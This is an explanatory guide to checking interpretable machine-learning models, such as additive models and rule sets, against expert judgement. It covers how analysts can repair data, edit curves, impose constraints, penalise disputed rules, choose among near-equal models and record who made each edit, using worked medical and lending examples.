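*Effect of Cognitive Biases on Human Understanding of Rule-Based Machine Learning Models* (Kliegr, 2017) examines twenty biases that might affect how people judge learned rules, including confirmation bias and the mere exposure effect, a preference for things one has met before. Kliegr's experiments supported five of the twenty, four of them only to a limited extent, and mere exposure was not one of the five. The rule-length study also found no significant effect of familiarity, so it is uncertain whether people accept a range because it is familiar.

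Errors can pass the check when a range looks familiar, even if experts have no such bias, because the check compares the range only with what the expert expects. The angina question in the American health survey is an example. Finding such errors takes tests that don't rely on an expert's surprise, such as comparing the dates of features and outcomes or trying the model on patients from another hospital.

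### What a mistaken expert can still contribute

Experts with such poor accuracy scores can still help with a range check, because its purpose is to find places worth investigating. Gennatas and colleagues expected the largest disagreements to mean either that the clinicians had misjudged a group or that a hidden variable was changing its risk. The rules came from patient outcomes and the judgements from medical knowledge, so an error in either could show up as a difference between them. For example, the clinicians overestimated the risk from old age, and the comparison showed that this belief needed examining.

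Finding an expert's mistake is useful in itself if the expert will work with the model. A doctor who overrates the risk from old age might override a correct low estimate for an 80-year-old patient, and no change to the model would prevent that. Evans and Moshonov similarly argue that people may refuse to give up a prior that expresses their sincere belief, but that it is still informative to know the prior conflicts with the data, especially when others will rely on the results.

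This defence of the check fails if the expert's answers are close to random. The check would then raise flags throughout the model, and they would direct the analyst's attention no better than picking ranges at random. Calibration questions can reveal this before the analyst investigates any flags. If the true answers fall outside five of an expert's ten 90 percent ranges, the analyst should widen that expert's distributions or find another expert before running the check.

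## What to do with a flagged range

What to do about a flagged range usually depends on why it was flagged. An impossible value means the data needs to be repaired, but if treatment really did lower the risk, repairing the data won't remove the effect. Any response can also damage the model, so the analyst needs to know what to check afterwards.

| Response | When it is justified | What it can break |
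|---|---|---|
| Repair the data and refit | The records contain codes, filled-in values or errors | Every curve may move, and new records may still contain the old codes |
| Add the missing variable | It explains the flag, and staff will know its value at prediction time | Sites that don't record it can't use the model |
| Remove the feature | The outcome changes it, or the model must not use it | Correlated features may take over its effect |
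| Edit the curve | The cause is known, and refitting would reproduce the range | The model may fit past cases less well |
| Impose a monotone constraint | Experts are sure of the direction over the whole range | It flattens real peaks and U-shapes |
| Penalize the disputed range | There are too many disputes to settle one by one | It weakens correct ranges where the experts are wrong |
| Refuse to predict | There are too few cases, or equally good models disagree | The refusals may fall mostly on one group |
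| Keep it, with a written reason | The investigation supports the model | The reason may not hold for other patients or uses |

### Repairing the data or adding a variable

If faulty records caused the flag, the analyst should correct them and refit the model instead of editing the curve, because the same records may have distorted other curves too. Refitting can move any of the curves, so the analyst needs to repeat the whole range check. New records need the same correction. If a clinic's software still sends 0 for an unmeasured BMI, a model refitted without the zeros will probably treat the patient as extremely thin. Clinicians can do some of this work themselves. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (2023) describes a platform on which healthcare professionals change the training data, by hand or automatically, using explanations of the data and the model.

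Adding a variable is the best response when something unrecorded, such as a breathing tube, explains the range, but often nobody has that variable. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, modelled where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Their EBM lowered the predicted chance of sliding where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres below the surface, although shallow water saturates more of the soil and should make sliding more likely. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and the ground had slid at two of them. The researchers suspect that soil type kept the other 19 in place, but their data didn't include it, so they edited the model instead.

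### Why removing a feature differs from editing it

Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans, 2,000 of them to people in one district. The default rate is 20 percent in the district and 10 percent elsewhere, and the lender's experts say an applicant's district should not count. The model's only other feature is whether the applicant uses a local savings bank. Of the 2,000 borrowers who use the bank, 80 percent live in the district, compared with 5 percent of the other borrowers. Both inside and outside the district, the bank's customers default at the same rate as other borrowers.

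An additive model with both features adds 0.81 to the log-odds of default for living in the district and nothing for using the savings bank. If the analyst removes the district and refits, the savings bank is the only feature left, and using it adds 0.63 because 18 percent of the bank's customers defaulted, compared with 10.5 percent of other borrowers. If the analyst instead keeps the fitted model and sets the district's centred contributions to zero, the savings bank's contribution stays at zero.

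| Borrower | Loans | Original risk | District removed, model refitted | District's curve set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the district, savings bank | 1,600 | 20% | 18% | 11.6% |
| In the district, other bank | 400 | 20% | 10.5% | 11.6% |
| Elsewhere, savings bank | 400 | 10% | 18% | 11.6% |
| Elsewhere, other bank | 7,600 | 10% | 10.5% | 11.6% |

Removal hardly helps most of the district's borrowers, and it nearly doubles the estimated risk of 400 people who have never lived there. The size of the transfer follows from the correlation:

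transferred effect = effect of the removed feature × difference in that feature between the remaining groups

Here that is 10 points × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5 points, the difference between 18 and 10.5 percent. Editing avoids the transfer, but this model then no longer distinguishes between borrowers. Its average estimate is also slightly below the true default rate of 12 percent, so the analyst would need to adjust the constant β₀.

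The analyst should still remove a feature that leaks the outcome, since its value won't be available or won't mean the same thing when the model is in use. The analyst should then look for correlated features that leak too.

Editing one curve can also go wrong when another curve compensates for it. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) reports a simulation in which a model given two nearly identical features learned curves that almost cancelled out. With the duplicate glucose columns whose curves are 2f and −f, an expert would object to the second, but deleting it would double the total effect of glucose. Merging the columns and refitting would be safer.

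Pair terms also need checking. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) notes that, without purification, they may contain part of a feature's own effect. Editing that feature's curve would leave this part unchanged. Hsiao and colleagues found that their model also subtracted 0.7 where shallow groundwater coincided with strong shaking. They replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance from the river, and then the parts of the three pair terms that differed most from the new curves.

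After the edits, accuracy on the test sites fell from 80 to 75 percent and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80, while false alarms rose from 6.9 to 12.2 percent of sites. Of the 165 predictions that changed, 109 went from right to wrong. Hsiao and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because the model's reasoning now agrees with physics. Their example is a site 90 metres from a river where the shaking was strong but the ground held. The original model got it right only because a pair term subtracted 3.7. The edited term adds 3.2, which makes the prediction wrong. If soil type explains such sites, the original model may fail in places with other soils, but the researchers did not test either version on another earthquake.

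### GAM Changer and later editing tools

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free program for editing an additive model's curves in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it, draw a straight line across it, level it with a neighbouring bin or set it to zero. Another tool makes the selected part rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible. As the user works, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for all cases, the selected cases or a subgroup such as women.

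A physician on the team used it on a model trained with the records of 26,564 children to predict who would receive treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The predicted risk peaked at a temperature of about 96°F. The physician knew of no reason why 96 should be worse than 95, so they replaced the peak with a straight line. For fast breathing, the physician made the curve rise steadily but didn't use a straight line, because that would have erased a plateau at rates common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

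The predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures. The physician raised it, although many of those readings were probably errors, because false alarms seemed safer than missed cases. Wang and colleagues point out that false alarms do more harm in prostate cancer screening, where an editor might prefer to lower the risk. An edited curve therefore reflects both medical knowledge and a judgement about harm. The sepsis model originally estimated which children doctors would treat, and after the edits it partly reflects which children one physician thinks doctors should treat.

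The team also asked seven data scientists to try the program for about an hour each on a model of loan repayment. They rated it 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. They were probably more enthusiastic than most users, because they had volunteered through the website of a library for such models. The study did not measure whether their edits improved the model. Several already edited models at work, some because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants.

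The result depends a lot on who does the editing. In the loan model, the score for repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0 to 3 percent of income. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of those five removed the rise anyway, one to make the relationship monotone and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. Another kept it, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first.

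In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) extend editing to neural networks. Their program, CoExplain, shows the network as a decision tree, turns the user's edited rules back into a network, and can suggest better thresholds or a different arrangement of rules. In a study with 43 participants, they compared it with a read-only tree and with editing by hand, using tasks about income, house prices and heart disease.

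| | Read-only | Edited by hand | Edited with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy against guideline rules | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Participants' success in predicting the heart disease model's output | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Average editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing by hand lowered accuracy on the original data by 19 percentage points, and CoExplain recovered about half of that. The improvement in understanding is not very surprising, because the participants who edited were predicting the output of rules they had helped to write. In an earlier study with 14 people from a university, Chen and colleagues found that users often struggled to choose thresholds, and one wanted to know the normal resting blood pressure. A clinician would know that, so the loss of accuracy might be smaller with experts,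 but an analyst should not let people edit thresholds in a field they don't know.

### Monotone constraints

An analyst who is sure of the direction of a feature's effect can require it during training instead of correcting the curve later. The other features' curves can then adjust, which may preserve some accuracy, but they will need checking again.

Singh and Castillo (2026) did this in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will reoffend. They built a points system in which a worse record can never lower the risk score and progress in rehabilitation can never raise it. Their models were significantly more accurate than the existing one, but Singh and Castillo had 17 times as much data as RisCanvi's developers, so the comparison doesn't show how the constraint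 itself affected accuracy.

A constraint is harmful if the true relationship changes direction, as it does for heart rate. It can also hide the effects of treatment. Suppose three neighbouring creatinine bins have contributions of +0.2, +0.9 and +0.3 to the risk of death, and the last is low because those patients receive dialysis. If the last two bins hold equal numbers of patients, the closest curve that never falls is +0.2, +0.6 and +0.6. This lowers the estimate for the middle group, whose high risk was real. Raising the last bin to +0.9 and leaving the middle one unchanged would be safer if the model will help decide who gets dialysis.

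### Penalizing disputed rules

With dozens of disputed rules, it may be impractical to decide on each one. Gennatas and colleagues propose letting the clinicians' answers influence the fit through a penalty. The algorithm chooses the rules' coefficients to minimize

prediction error + λ × Σₖ (|Dₖ| / sₖ) × |cₖ|

Here cₖ is the coefficient of rule k, Dₖ is its rank difference, and sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers about it. The penalty pushes the coefficients of rules with large rank differences towards zero, but it is weaker when the clinicians disagree among themselves. For example, a rule with a rank difference of 30 has a weight of 50 if the standard deviation is 0.6, but only 25 if it is 1.2. If the clinicians all gave the same answer, sₖ would be zero and the formula would fail, so sₖ needs a minimum value above zero.

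The softer version reduces the influence of those disagreements:

prediction error + λ × Σₖ [1 + γ × |Dₖ| / (sₖ + 4 × s_max)] × cₖ²

The largest standard deviation for any rule is s_max, and γ sets how much the rank differences matter. The denominator ranges from 4 to 5 times s_max, so disagreement among clinicians can weaken a rule's extra penalty by at most 20 percent. If s_max is 1.2, the weights for the rule with a rank difference of 30 are 5.6 and 5.0 instead of 50 and 25. Every rule also receives a basic penalty, even when the clinicians and the data agree on the rule.

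In the first formula, λ sets how far to trust the clinicians over the data. At zero, their answers have no effect, and at very high values, only rules with a rank difference of zero remain. Gennatas and colleagues want λ, like the number of rules to remove, chosen on independent data, ideally from another institution. The usual method is to hold back some of the training data and pick the value that gives the best predictions on it. Because the held-back cases share the errors of the rest, with enough data this method will set λ to zero and discard the clinicians' knowledge.

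Neither formula distinguishes a bad rule from a clinician's mistake. When clinicians agree on a wrong answer, their answers have a small standard deviation, so a correct rule receives a heavy penalty. In the Boston data, the penalty would have weakened the correct rules about high blood urea. It is better to investigate the largest disagreements first and exempt any rules that turn out to be correct.

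### Choosing among nearly equal models

When a dataset's Rashomon set is large, the analyst may find an almost equally accurate model without the flagged range. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the world produces many good models, and that simple ones are likely to be among them. Medical outcomes and loan defaults are noisy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) says that good models can differ dramatically in which features matter, what they predict for individuals, and how fair they are.

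For additive models with binned features, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate the Rashomon set by an ellipsoid:

(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

The vector ω lists the model's bin scores, ω_c is the centre of the set, and the matrix Q describes how quickly the fit worsens in each direction. The left side is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge, where the model is only just good enough.

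Suppose the centre has scores of 0.5 and 0.3 for two neighbouring glucose bins, a and b, and the other scores stay fixed. The condition might then be

(a − 0.5)² / 0.04 + (b − 0.3)² / 0.16 ≤ 1

An expert says that risk never falls as glucose rises, so b must be at least a. The closest scores that satisfy this condition are 0.46 for both bins, which makes the left side 0.20. This change uses about a fifth of the loss of fit that the analyst was willing to accept. Editing both scores to 0.9 instead would make the left side 6.25, far outside the set. The method of Zhong and colleagues can check edits in this way and move any that fail back into the set.

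Similar tools exist for decision trees. *VAR* mentions TimberTrek, an interface for browsing near-optimal trees. Listing those trees used to take a lot of time and memory, but *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports an algorithm that regularly finds almost all of them with a small fraction of both.

When many models are acceptable, it is unclear which one to use for a particular person. Singh and Castillo found that their near-equal models agreed about individuals much more often than the theoretical minimum. Where the predictions differ, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the estimated risks. This suits settings where a wrongly high score can deprive someone of their liberty. A hospital deciding whom to treat would have reason to use the highest estimate instead.

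This approach works best when several models fit the data about equally well, for example because a bin holds few patients or two features are nearly the same. It can fail when errors such as miscoded records make a bad range useful for prediction. Models without that range will then fit worse and may fall outside the Rashomon set. If they do, the analyst has to repair the data or accept a larger loss of measured accuracy.

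### Refusing to predict, or keeping the range

Sometimes it is best to give no prediction for cases in the flagged range. Software should refuse a BMI of 0 and ask for a measurement. It also makes sense to withhold a prediction where the model learned the range from very few patients. The analyst can find other unreliable cases by comparing the predictions of equally good models. In tests on medical data, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that combining models and predicting only where they were consistent improved accuracy and stability.

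Part of that improvement comes from leaving out hard cases, which somebody still has to decide. Suppose a model is 90 percent accurate for 900 patients and 60 percent accurate for another 100, which makes it 87 percent accurate overall. If it refuses to classify those 100, its reported accuracy rises to 90 percent. If doctors then judge the 100 correctly 75 percent of the time, the accuracy for all 1,000 is 88.5 percent. If the doctors do no better than the model, refusal has only added work. An analyst should also check which patients are refused, since a group with few records may wait longer for every decision.

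If the investigation supports the model, the range should stay, with a note of the evidence and the population it applies to. The note on the lower risk of patients with AIDS should warn against using the model to decide who gets an intensive care bed.

### Testing a change

Editing a small range can lower accuracy noticeably within that range while barely changing overall accuracy. GAM Changer's developers used it to examine a pneumonia model that gave patients over 100 about the same risk as patients 30 years younger. When they raised the risk to match that of slightly younger patients, accuracy in a sample of 5,000 fell by only 0.04 percentage points. But the edit affected just 28 of those patients, and it turned two correct predictions of survival into predictions of death, which lowered accuracy within the group by 7 points. The program also showed that the 28 were disproportionately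 women, because women live longer.

Even the subgroup figure is rough, since two errors in 28 patients are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 24 percent. The team had also drawn the 5,000 patients from the training data. That is good enough for catching unintended effects during editing, but the final test needs patients whom nobody looked at while making the change.

Those patients should preferably come from another hospital or a later period, since Gennatas and colleagues saw a benefit from removing disputed rules only when the coding or the period had changed. Waiting for data from a later period can take years. For example, Singh and Castillo tested their models on people released in 2019, whose five-year follow-up ended in 2024.

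Even a test on data from a new hospital may be misleading about an edit that removes a treatment effect. Wang and colleagues set the contribution of asthma to zero, which gives patients with asthma an average risk. Wherever doctors treat these patients early and intensively, the edit will make the model less accurate, although it may make the model safer for deciding whom to admit. The analyst should decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for such an edit, and monitor patients closely once the model is in use. Wang and colleagues planned such monitoring for the sepsis model in a large hospital.

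### Recording who decided and why

One of the seven data scientists worried that anybody with an editing tool could "just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer keeps a history in which each edit has a time, an identifier and a message explaining it, and users must confirm every edit before saving the model. Another of the data scientists put their own name in the messages, as their company requires. A record of the age edit might look like this, with the last three entries invented:

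| Entry | Age over 100 in the pneumonia model |
|---|---|
| Flag | Predicted risk of death drops after 100 |
| Likely cause | Not established: too few patients, or unusually healthy survivors |
| Change | Risk set equal to that of slightly younger patients |
| Reason | Underestimating the risk could deprive old patients of care |
| Measured effect | Two more false alarms among 28 affected patients, who were disproportionately women |
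| Rejected alternative | Refusing to predict for patients over 100 |
| Decided by | Names of the physician and the analyst, with the date |
| Review | When the hospital has records of 200 patients over 100 |

The record should also contain the original curve. Editing the model doesn't change the data, so the drop after 100 will probably return the next time somebody refits the model. That person needs to know that the drop appeared before and how the team dealt with it.
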